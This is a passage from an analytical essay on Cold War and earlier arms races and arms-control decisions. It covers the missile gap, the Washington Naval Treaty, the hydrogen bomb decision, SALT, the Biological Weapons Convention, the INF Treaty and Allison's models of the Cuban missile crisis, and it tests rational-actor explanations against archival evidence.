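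The CIA and the armed services produced these estimates together. They had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. A draft briefing of February 1961 said the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had to because the threat was so important. They had seen no missile bases, but did not treat this as evidence that there were none, because their aircraft had not photographed the whole country.

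The analysts estimated the size of the Soviet missile force by asking what a rational Soviet government would do. They believed that the Soviets could build ICBMs quickly and that a large force would give them the best chance of an advantage in about 1961, so they predicted one. But Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed better ones. At a panel discussion published in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali added that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to spend more on consumer goods. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have because he feared that the United States would exploit his weakness. This was a calculated bluff, but it encouraged the Americans to build more.

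The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", but the agency was judging work that it had led. British analysts with very similar raw intelligence forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did relatively poorly on medium-range missiles. Lack of information therefore explains only part of the American error, and the rest came from assumptions about Soviet aims.

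According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, another member of the JFK Library panel, these assumptions also made the estimates slow to fall. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence predicted 500 Soviet bombers. When the CIA found that Soviet factories could not be building so many, others concluded the Soviet Union must have switched to missiles, and predicted 500 of those. CIA analysts later hesitated to suggest there were only a dozen missiles, because so small a force would have meant the Soviet Union was not preparing a surprise attack.

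The services' estimates tended to match their interests. The Air Force, which operated the bombers and land-based missiles, often argued for higher figures. The Army, which had no long-range missile force to expand, argued for lower ones. The low estimates were closer to the truth, but Kaplan points out that officials did not take them seriously because the Army and Navy also seemed to have something to gain. Air Force staff leaked high estimates to journalists, and President Eisenhower could not fully rebut them without exposing secret spy flights.

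The evidence about contractors is thinner. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories before joining the CIA, told the panel that people in the industry sincerely believed they were behind, but worked under Air Force contracts and had no independent information. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* reported that "missilemen" wanted more Atlas missiles to fill the gap, though they had not yet persuaded the Air Force's own commanders. These accounts show that people with a stake in missiles promoted them, but not how much they influenced the final number.

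John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 campaign for president. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, quotes his most powerful line, that the country was "gambling with our survival". Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed him on Soviet missiles in July 1960. When Kennedy asked how American forces compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, concludes that Kennedy knew about the intelligence but could still legitimately side with the Air Force, because the evidence was not yet conclusive. The first successful spy satellite flew that August, but satellites did not rule out large hidden deployments in Siberia until late 1961.

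### Why the United States kept building

By the middle of 1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines. Later that year, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He still recommended a total of 1,887 land- and submarine-based missiles by mid-1967. These included 1,000 Minutemen, a new ICBM that the Air Force could keep in protected silos. The armed services wanted 3,569 missiles, including 2,600 Minutemen.

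McNamara's reasons were mostly strategic. He wanted enough weapons to survive a Soviet attack, destroy the remaining Soviet bombers and missiles, and keep a reserve that could destroy Soviet cities. He also wanted to avoid being outnumbered if the Soviet force grew quickly. Under the Air Force's highest forecast, each country would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964. He rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because trying to build one might provoke an arms race.

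The larger force that the services wanted would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. In McNamara's middle scenario for 1967, either force would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger one would destroy 25 per cent of the protected missile sites instead of 7 per cent, but McNamara did not think this was worth the money.

Kaplan gives a different explanation for the 1,000 Minutemen. In his account, the White House wanted 600, the heads of the armed services wanted 2,000, and Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and ICBMs, wanted 10,000. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara said he could not get the service chiefs to accept fewer. McNamara was cancelling several of their other programmes at the time and needed to limit their opposition.

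The two explanations are compatible. McNamara's memorandum explains why the United States wanted a large protected force, and the bargaining explains why it bought 1,000 Minutemen rather than 600. But the memorandum also contains an argument for waiting rather than building for the highest forecast in advance. McNamara was confident of detecting a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, and he was expanding the factories so that they could produce more than 60 Minutemen a month.

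### Mistaken sprints

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that able, well-meaning experts twice believed they were in a desperate race and "sprinted" when the rival was not, first over the atomic bomb and then over missiles. The Manhattan Project, the American atomic programme, cost 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output in 1944, brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. The missile build-up hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. They think better intelligence could have delayed both kinds of weapon.

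Belfield and Ruhl do not claim that every sprint is mistaken, or that every mistaken sprint is harmful. They agree that scientists were right to support the atomic project in 1942, given what they knew. They advise gathering information about rivals and being sceptical of alarming claims, especially about software, whose capabilities are harder to verify than those of traditional weapons. They cite the researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match it.

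In their missile example, they repeat a doubtful claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former adviser on nuclear war planning, that the 1961 intelligence estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The CIA's review gives 10 to 25 launchers for the September estimate, and the historian John Prados told the JFK Library panel that the number four never appeared in any national estimate. Both figures are far below the earlier forecasts, so the correction does not affect their main point.

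*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) is a longer essay on the same cases. One reader objected that it relied on hindsight, since the fears could have been correct and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe. Belfield accepted that the early decisions in 1939–42 and about 1957–59 were defensible, but found it more striking that the build-ups continued after the United States had accurate information.

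### When arming against a possible threat is sound

Expected utility shows why a false alarm can still justify a weapons programme. Suppose that a government would suffer a loss of 100 if it faced an armed rival without having the weapon itself, and that having the weapon would prevent this loss. If the programme costs 5, the government should start it when it puts the chance that the rival is building the weapon above 5 per cent. When the chance is only slightly above 5 per cent, the rival will usually turn out not to be building the weapon, but starting the programme is still a sound decision.

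The threshold changes if the programme provokes the rival into a race that costs another 15. It also changes if the government has already spent 4 of the 5, because it cannot get that money back.

| | Further cost | Continue if the chance of a rival programme is above |
|---|---|---|
| New programme, no reaction from the rival | 5 | 5% |
| New programme that provokes a race | 20 | 20% |
| Nearly finished programme, no reaction | 1 | 1% |
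| Nearly finished programme that provokes a race | 16 | 16% |

If new evidence lowers the estimated chance from 40 per cent to 2 per cent, the government should cancel a new programme, and should finish a nearly complete one only if doing so will not provoke a race. Defenders of the rational-actor model can therefore explain some decisions to continue, but they have to count the rival's likely reaction against continuing.

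This reasoning applies to the start of the atomic project, the effort after 1957 to build missiles that could survive an attack, and a British decision in 1909 to order some extra ships and prepare to build more. Churchill later wrote that he and Lloyd George had been right about the number of German battleships but wrong about the larger danger, since Britain was at war with Germany five years after the decision.

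Uncertainty about a rival does not excuse poor use of the evidence. A government can prepare for the possibility that Germany will have 21 battleships without telling its prime minister that this is probable. The German threat cannot justify continuing the atomic project after the Allies had good evidence that there was no German bomb, although the war with Japan might. Uncertainty about future Soviet plans is a reason to have a protected missile force and spare factory capacity, but it does not explain why the number of Minuteman missiles depended on what the service chiefs would accept.

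A rational government would also pay for better information when so much depends on it. Eisenhower ordered the development of spy planes and satellites, which eventually disproved the missile gap. But the new information changed estimates of the Soviet arsenal more than it changed the number of missiles the United States built, because by then the armed services had plans and budgets to defend.

### What case studies can establish

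Archives are most useful for establishing people's reasons and the order of events. Fisher's letter shows that the navy had heard an innocent explanation for the early German orders months before the scare. Compton's memorandum shows that a leading scientist predicted German bombs without any intelligence about the German programme.

The surviving papers are incomplete, and many were written to persuade. Dumas seems to have given his warning about the German shipyards in person, and only one of the reports from Dawson's informant in Germany survives. McNamara's memorandum had to justify a budget to the president, so he would have been unlikely to admit in it that he had settled on a number to placate the service chiefs.

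The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Writers return to the naval scare, the German bomb and the missile gap because the feared threat failed to appear, so these three cases cannot show how often leaders overestimate their rivals. Leaders have also underestimated them. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, much earlier than American intelligence had expected. Belfield acknowledged that his essay did not define a full set of cases or show that its examples were typical, and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. To estimate how common mistaken sprints are, a researcher would have to list the occasions when leaders believed a rival was racing, without first checking whether they were right.

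## How leaders decided for or against restraint: evidence from the archives

Leaders have sometimes agreed with a rival not to build a weapon, or to destroy weapons they already had. These decisions are a harder test for rational-actor models than decisions to arm, because two governments have to choose restraint at the same time and each has to win over the legislators, officials and officers who could block it at home.

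### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan each planned new battleships. President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line vessels and taken the American fleet past the British, according to the U.S. Navy. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, President Warren Harding's secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap many of those they had, and keep the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

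The United States, Britain and Japan would all save money by limiting their navies. The United States would scrap fifteen new ships, thirteen of them still under construction, and save hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and conservative newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded cuts, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In Japan, the navy alone took about a third of the national budget.

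Japan found the ratio hard to accept because its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American naval planners broadly agreed, which is why Hughes offered 60, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's chief delegate, an admiral and the serving navy minister, overruled the officers who protested. In a message for the navy ministry that December, he reasoned that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing money, and that only the United States could lend it. In an open race, the richer United States could have pushed Japan well below 60 per cent. The United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* counts as a substantial Japanese advantage in Northeast Asia.

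Hughes knew how far Japan would retreat because Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, an American code-breaking office, had solved the Japanese diplomatic cipher. By the U.S. Army's count, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. In one, Tokyo told its delegates to accept 60 per cent if they could get no more. The code-breakers had removed the private information that Fearon blames for failed bargains, but only for one side. Knowing Japan's limit helped Hughes hold firm, although he had proposed 60 per cent before the message arrived and Tokyo was already prepared to accept it. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the bureau's intelligence from the conference as "of mixed importance".

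American policy is harder to explain as the choice of a single actor, since the United States was the country most likely to win a naval race. Harding at first resisted calling a conference. Senator William Borah had opposed joining the League of Nations and wanted to show that staying out did not require a larger navy. He tried to cut battleship funding and introduced a resolution calling for talks, which Congress passed overwhelmingly. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the pursuit of political advantage at home brought the leaders to Washington.

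Outsiders could count battleships under construction, so the treaty avoided the trade-off over inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. In later talks on broader limits, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, and Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses.

The battleship race stopped for more than a decade, but the navies competed instead in cruisers and smaller ships, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. Kato died in 1923, his opponents gradually took control of the Japanese navy, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A model of the three governments as rational actors would have predicted that a bargain on battleships was possible, but not that the president who offered it was reluctant or how much Japan's consent depended on one admiral.

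### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In the autumn of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, American officials had to decide whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought the programme had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight who attended the meeting advised against it.

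In 1949, six members of the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, because it could be used only to kill civilians in enormous numbers. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could detect a foreign test from a distance, and that its atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if a rival broke the pledge. Their proposal would therefore not have required either side to admit inspectors, which was the usual difficulty with arms control.

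President Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that took about seven minutes, they recommended going ahead. According to those present, Lilienthal began to explain his doubts and Truman cut him short. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

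This is how a player reasons in a prisoner's dilemma, and a model that treats the United States as a single decision-maker with those payoffs correctly predicts the decision. But Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, not whether it would still do so if the United States held back, and nobody put the Fermi–Rabi proposal to Moscow to find out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, were pressing for the bomb, and another senator had gone on television and revealed the secret debate. By January, restraint would have hurt Truman politically even if he had thought it wise.

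The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Historians still argue about whether a test ban could have prevented these tests. In 1952 a panel of consultants led by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the American test and seeking a ban. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the United States missed a chance by not trying. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, argued that waiting would have carried little military risk. The United States already had a large lead in atomic bombs, and in the same month as its hydrogen test it exploded a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

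Soviet evidence suggests that an agreement was probably out of reach. Soviet physicists were working on hydrogen bomb designs by 1948, so Truman's announcement did not start their programme. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of this work and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

York and Sakharov could both be right. Suppose a delay to test Soviet intentions would have harmed the United States by 1 unit, and a world without hydrogen bombs was worth 50 units to it. The delay would have been worthwhile if the chance of success was above 2 per cent. Sakharov's testimony is a good reason to think the chance was small, but Truman and his advisers never tried to estimate it.

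### Missile defences and multiple warheads, 1972

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

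The strategic case for limiting missile defences was sound. If a country strikes first, its defences need to stop only the missiles its victim has left, so a rival that sees such defences going up has reason to build more missiles. Two rational governments might well agree to avoid this expense, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite, because the large radars used in missile defence are easy to see.

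*The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that, on the American side, the limit on missile defences came out of a fight between officials who wanted opposite things. Nixon had promised conservative voters that he would restore American superiority. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system called Safeguard, with a dozen major sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and the head of the arms control agency, Gerard Smith, thought any such system dangerous and wanted to freeze construction.

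The Senate decided the matter unintentionally. In August 1969 it split 50–50 on paying for Safeguard's first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund more than the two sites in that phase, so they began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. Smith and Rogers supported low limits because they disliked missile defence. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle.

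That summer, the Senate seemed willing to pay for more missile defence sites if they protected missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, eventually concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. In the treaty, supporters of missile defence kept the right to test and a clause that let either side withdraw, as the United States did in 2002.

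A model that treats the government as a single decision-maker could have predicted low limits on missile defence, but for the wrong reasons. Laird and Packard still wanted a large system, but their estimate of how the Senate would vote changed, and American policy changed with it.

Multiple warheads, or MIRVs, let one missile attack several targets. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based missiles. By 1975 it had put three warheads on 550 of them, so the 1,054 missiles carried 2,154 warheads. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, and the Soviet Union began in 1973. In April 1970 the American negotiators offered a ban that required inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Soviet leaders had always rejected. The Soviet negotiators offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have stopped the American programme while letting their own catch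 up.

Each offer was a reasonable move for a government trying to protect its relative position, and a model of such governments would have predicted no agreement. The American choice is harder to defend as a long-term calculation. The United States had justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, which the ABM Treaty now restricted. Its lead was also temporary, and the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that these warheads could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

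### The Biological Weapons Convention

In April 1972, a month before the SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. It has no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would have cheated.

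The United States complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty existed. His officials thought the weapons were unpredictable and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Given these payoffs, it did better by giving up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it could sign a treaty that had no inspections.

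The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

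Many people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. American intelligence may have helped create the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on SALT, reported that the FBI used double agents to convince Moscow that a secret American programme continued. If so, the deception may have encouraged the weapons work that the treaty was supposed to end.

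This evidence is much weaker for the leaders who approved the expansion than for the scientists who carried it out. The key political and military records from the early 1970s remain closed, and managers had an obvious motive to tell their staff that the enemy was doing the same work. The expansion can also be explained without a false belief about the enemy. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biologist, persuaded the leadership that new genetic techniques had military uses, and the programme brought money to a science that Stalin's government had badly damaged.

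A model that treats each state as a single chooser predicts Soviet cheating if it assumes only that Soviet leaders valued the weapons and did not expect to be caught. It predicts American compliance only if the analyst knows how little American officials valued the weapons. Soviet officials who thought no rational superpower would give up such a weapon made much the same mistake as the American analysts who predicted the missile gap.

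### Two-level games and SALT II

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home whose support a deal needs. He called all the agreements that would gain enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

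Suppose two leaders are discussing how many inspections a treaty should allow each year. The leader who wants inspections would accept as few as 5, and the other would permit up to 12, so they could agree on any number from 5 to 12. But the first leader's legislature demands at least 10, and the second leader's generals will tolerate no more than 8, so no number is acceptable to all four. Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States asked for seven inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. The two governments settled for a partial ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors.

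A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully warn that the legislature will reject anything less. But it also makes the negotiator's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot get it approved. Biffi and Winkler explain in *When Win-Sets Turn Volatile* that a negotiator who cannot show that they can get a deal approved at home may put the whole negotiation at risk.

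In June 1979, President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which set equal limits on long-range missiles and bombers, with a lower limit for missiles carrying multiple, independently targeted warheads. Carter needed 67 Senate votes to ratify the treaty. Critics argued that it left the Soviet Union with too many heavy missiles and that the United States could not check compliance well enough. To win over sceptics, Carter approved a large new missile, the MX, shortly before he signed.

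*Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that presidents with a reputation as doves find it harder to convince others that an arms treaty is safe, and that they need endorsements from well-informed legislators. To get these endorsements, they often have to make concessions on other military programmes.

Late in the summer of 1979, a senator announced that there was a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The brigade had been there since 1962, but the uproar delayed the SALT II treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by only 9 votes to 6. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

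A model that treats each country as a single decision-maker would have wrongly predicted that the treaty would enter into force, since both leaders wanted it and had agreed on every detail. The same model better fits the later behavior of both governments, which largely kept to the main limits until 1986, presumably because each still preferred them to an open race. The Soviet Union did commit violations. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) identifies these as developing a new missile and encrypting test data that the Soviets were supposed to share.

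### The INF Treaty, 1987

President Ronald Reagan later won the Senate's approval, by 93 votes to 5, for a far more intrusive treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors into its bases.

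The dispute had begun in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded with a plan to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the plan if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse it. It did, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived.

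Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, eventually accepted similar terms. In October 1986 he told the party leadership that if the Soviet Union did not compromise, it would be drawn into an arms race that it would lose, because its economy was already at its limit. He also thought his predecessors had been wrong to deploy the SS-20, because it had led the United States to place fast, accurate missiles close to Soviet territory. At first he would sign only if Reagan also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences, but he dropped this condition in February 1987.

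Gorbachev could also overrule the people most likely to object. He had replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with an ally. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss the defence minister and other senior officers. His generals particularly resented giving up the SS-23, a new missile that they said had a range below the treaty's threshold, but they did not stop him.

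Inspections had been the largest obstacle in earlier talks. Egel and Vaynman write that Soviet leaders had feared that inspections would expose military sites to attack and that openness with the West would make Soviet citizens doubt their own system. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders changed their view of how much secrecy they needed. Some Americans then became nervous about Soviet inspectors. In 1988, while discussing a further treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted against the effect on American security.

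Those who think the United States won by bargaining from strength can fit all this into a single-chooser model, in which a rational Soviet government abandoned its old policy because the Pershing missiles had made it dangerous and the economy was weakening. This explains why a deal became more attractive during the 1980s, but not why Gorbachev accepted the zero option when his predecessors, who faced the same missiles and many of the same economic problems in 1983 and 1984, had not. An analyst could have predicted the change only by knowing that Gorbachev's beliefs about Soviet security differed from theirs and that he had enough power to act on them.

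Reagan and his advisers met in a Miami hotel in September 1987, as the treaty was being completed, to decide how much verification to demand. They still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to comply (Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*, 2026). In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman argues that these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

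### When upheaval helps

Vaynman collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles. She asked whether two adversaries were more likely to sign an agreement when one of them was going through political upheaval. She counted changes of leader or cabinet as one type of upheaval, and demonstrations, riots and strikes as another.

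The book is based on Vaynman's doctoral dissertation, which covers 1816 to 2007. She found in it that both types of upheaval made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. She argues that upheaval makes outsiders less certain how a government will behave. This matters most when outsiders had been confident before, and it can lead to an agreement in two ways.

On the hedging route, a state has trusted its rival to show restraint without a formal agreement. Upheaval raises doubts, so the state seeks a written deal with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. On the risking route, a state has refused any deal because it was convinced that its rival would cheat. Upheaval creates some chance that the rival has changed, so a deal is now worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections.

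Suppose a state gains 7 from informal restraint if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats. With light monitoring, it gains 6 if the rival complies and loses 6 if the rival cheats. With heavy monitoring, it gains 4 or loses 2, because inspections are costly but catch cheating early. Having no deal is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
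|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | Heavy monitoring |
| 90% | −8.3 | −4.8 | −1.4 | No deal |

A state that trusted its rival moves from the first row to the second, and one that distrusted its rival moves from the last row to the third. In the third row, the state still thinks the rival will probably cheat. It does not need to believe that a reformer has taken over, or even know whether the new leader is better than the old one.

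The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of the risking route. She also studies the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. Her example of hedging is the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan. Elections had changed the government in both countries, and they then agreed on measures such as giving notice of missile tests. A further case is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which followed the election of a new Iranian president in 2013.

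Vaynman's theory is itself a rational-actor explanation. Domestic politics matters because a state that sees upheaval in its rival rationally revises its estimate of that rival. A model that treats each state as a single decision-maker could therefore include her finding, but only if the analyst allowed the rival's goals to change.

Most political scientists have associated uncertainty with failed negotiations and war. Biffi and Winkler found that countries with more domestic uncertainty were less likely to sign trade agreements. A negotiator who cannot tell what voters and legislators will accept next year has reason not to sign anything binding. Governments signed about 28 trade agreements a year between 1990 and 2004, but only about 16 a year between 2005 and 2020. Biffi and Winkler think rising domestic uncertainty is one neglected reason for the decline.

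Vaynman's theory concerns a government's uncertainty about its rival, while Biffi and Winkler's concerns its uncertainty about its own supporters. The same upheaval can cause both kinds of uncertainty, so it may make a foreign government keener to negotiate while making the unstable government less able to deliver. SALT II failed for the second reason. Reagan was also politically weak in 1987, but he was a well-known hawk and had little trouble with ratification. Trade agreements may also suffer more from domestic uncertainty than arms agreements do, because they directly affect the incomes of many voters.

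New leaders can raise the risk of conflict as well as the chance of a treaty. *Same as the Old Boss?*, a study of strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, found that disputes were more likely to escalate early in some leaders' time in office. These leaders included autocrats who inherited their predecessor's supporters, as Gorbachev arguably did. A rival unsure about a new leader may test that leader's resolve instead of offering talks.

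Vaynman's own evidence also calls for caution. An economic crisis can both cause riots and make a government want to spend less on weapons, so riots may precede a treaty without causing it. She acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking on the INF Treaty are scarce, and she has to infer that Soviet leaders wondered whether American policy might change. Upheaval is also far more common than arms control. If it doubled the chance that two rivals would sign an agreement in a given year from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, a forecaster who always predicted no agreement after an upheaval would still be right 99 times out of 100.

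## How leaders decided in crises: 1914, 1962 and 1983

In a crisis, a few leaders give the important decisions their full attention and make them within days. Rational-actor models ought to fit such decisions better than they fit weapons programmes or treaty negotiations, which involve many people over many years. Political scientists have debated this most in the case of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

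On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy's aides told him that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and a group of advisers known as the ExComm debated how to respond, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade to stop more weapons arriving. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even", according to Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969).

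### Allison's three explanations

In that article and in his 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, the political scientist Graham Allison asked why the Soviet Union sent the missiles, why the United States chose a blockade, and why the Soviet Union backed down. He answered each question using three different models. The rational-actor model treats each government as a single rational actor. The organisational model treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations following routines, which leaders can start but cannot quickly change. In the bargaining model, a government's actions result from bargaining among officials with different interests and different amounts of power, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

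In the rational-actor account, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba to make up for his shortage of intercontinental missiles. American officials had revealed in late 1961 that they knew how few he had. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach Washington and would cost much less than a new intercontinental force. He may also have expected a weak response, because Kennedy had let the Bay of Pigs invasion fail in 1961, when CIA-backed Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro.

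This account explains why the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, but not how its troops installed them. The troops laid out the sites in their usual pattern, which American analysts could recognise, and did not camouflage them until after the U-2 flights. A government that needed secrecy until the missiles were ready is unlikely to have planned this, but units following standard procedures might well have done it. For the bargaining model, Allison suggested that Khrushchev faced criticism at home over Berlin, the economy and cuts to the army, and wanted an easy success. This was mostly conjecture, because Allison had little evidence from inside the Soviet government.

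A rational American government might have chosen the blockade because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an attack, and left the next move to Khrushchev. Most of the ExComm at first preferred an air strike. Kennedy wanted a "surgical" one that would hit only the missiles, but the Air Force had planned much heavier bombing and could not guarantee that even this would destroy all the missiles. The Navy already had ships nearby and a plan for a blockade. In the bargaining account, Kennedy had to act because Republicans had made Cuba an issue in the November elections. His brother Robert, the attorney general, and his aide Theodore Sorensen favoured the blockade over the air strike that military leaders wanted.

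The settlement looks like the easiest of the three decisions for the rational-actor model to explain. Khrushchev faced stronger American forces near Cuba and a much larger American nuclear arsenal, and he preferred withdrawal to war. In an organisational explanation, it also mattered that the Soviet government had no plan for what to do if the United States discovered the missiles early and acted. Allison used the bargaining model to guess that Kennedy had privately offered something in return.

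### What the tapes and Soviet records changed

Kennedy had secretly recorded the ExComm's meetings, and the American government released the tapes in stages during the 1980s and 1990s. Over the same period, Soviet and American veterans of the crisis began to discuss it together at conferences, and historians gained access to some Soviet documents.

These sources confirmed Allison's guess. The United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, and on 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded their removal. On the tapes, Kennedy repeatedly argues that most of the world would consider this a fair trade, while most of his advisers object that it would betray Turkey and damage NATO. That evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would leave Turkey within months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. The last missiles were gone by April 1963.

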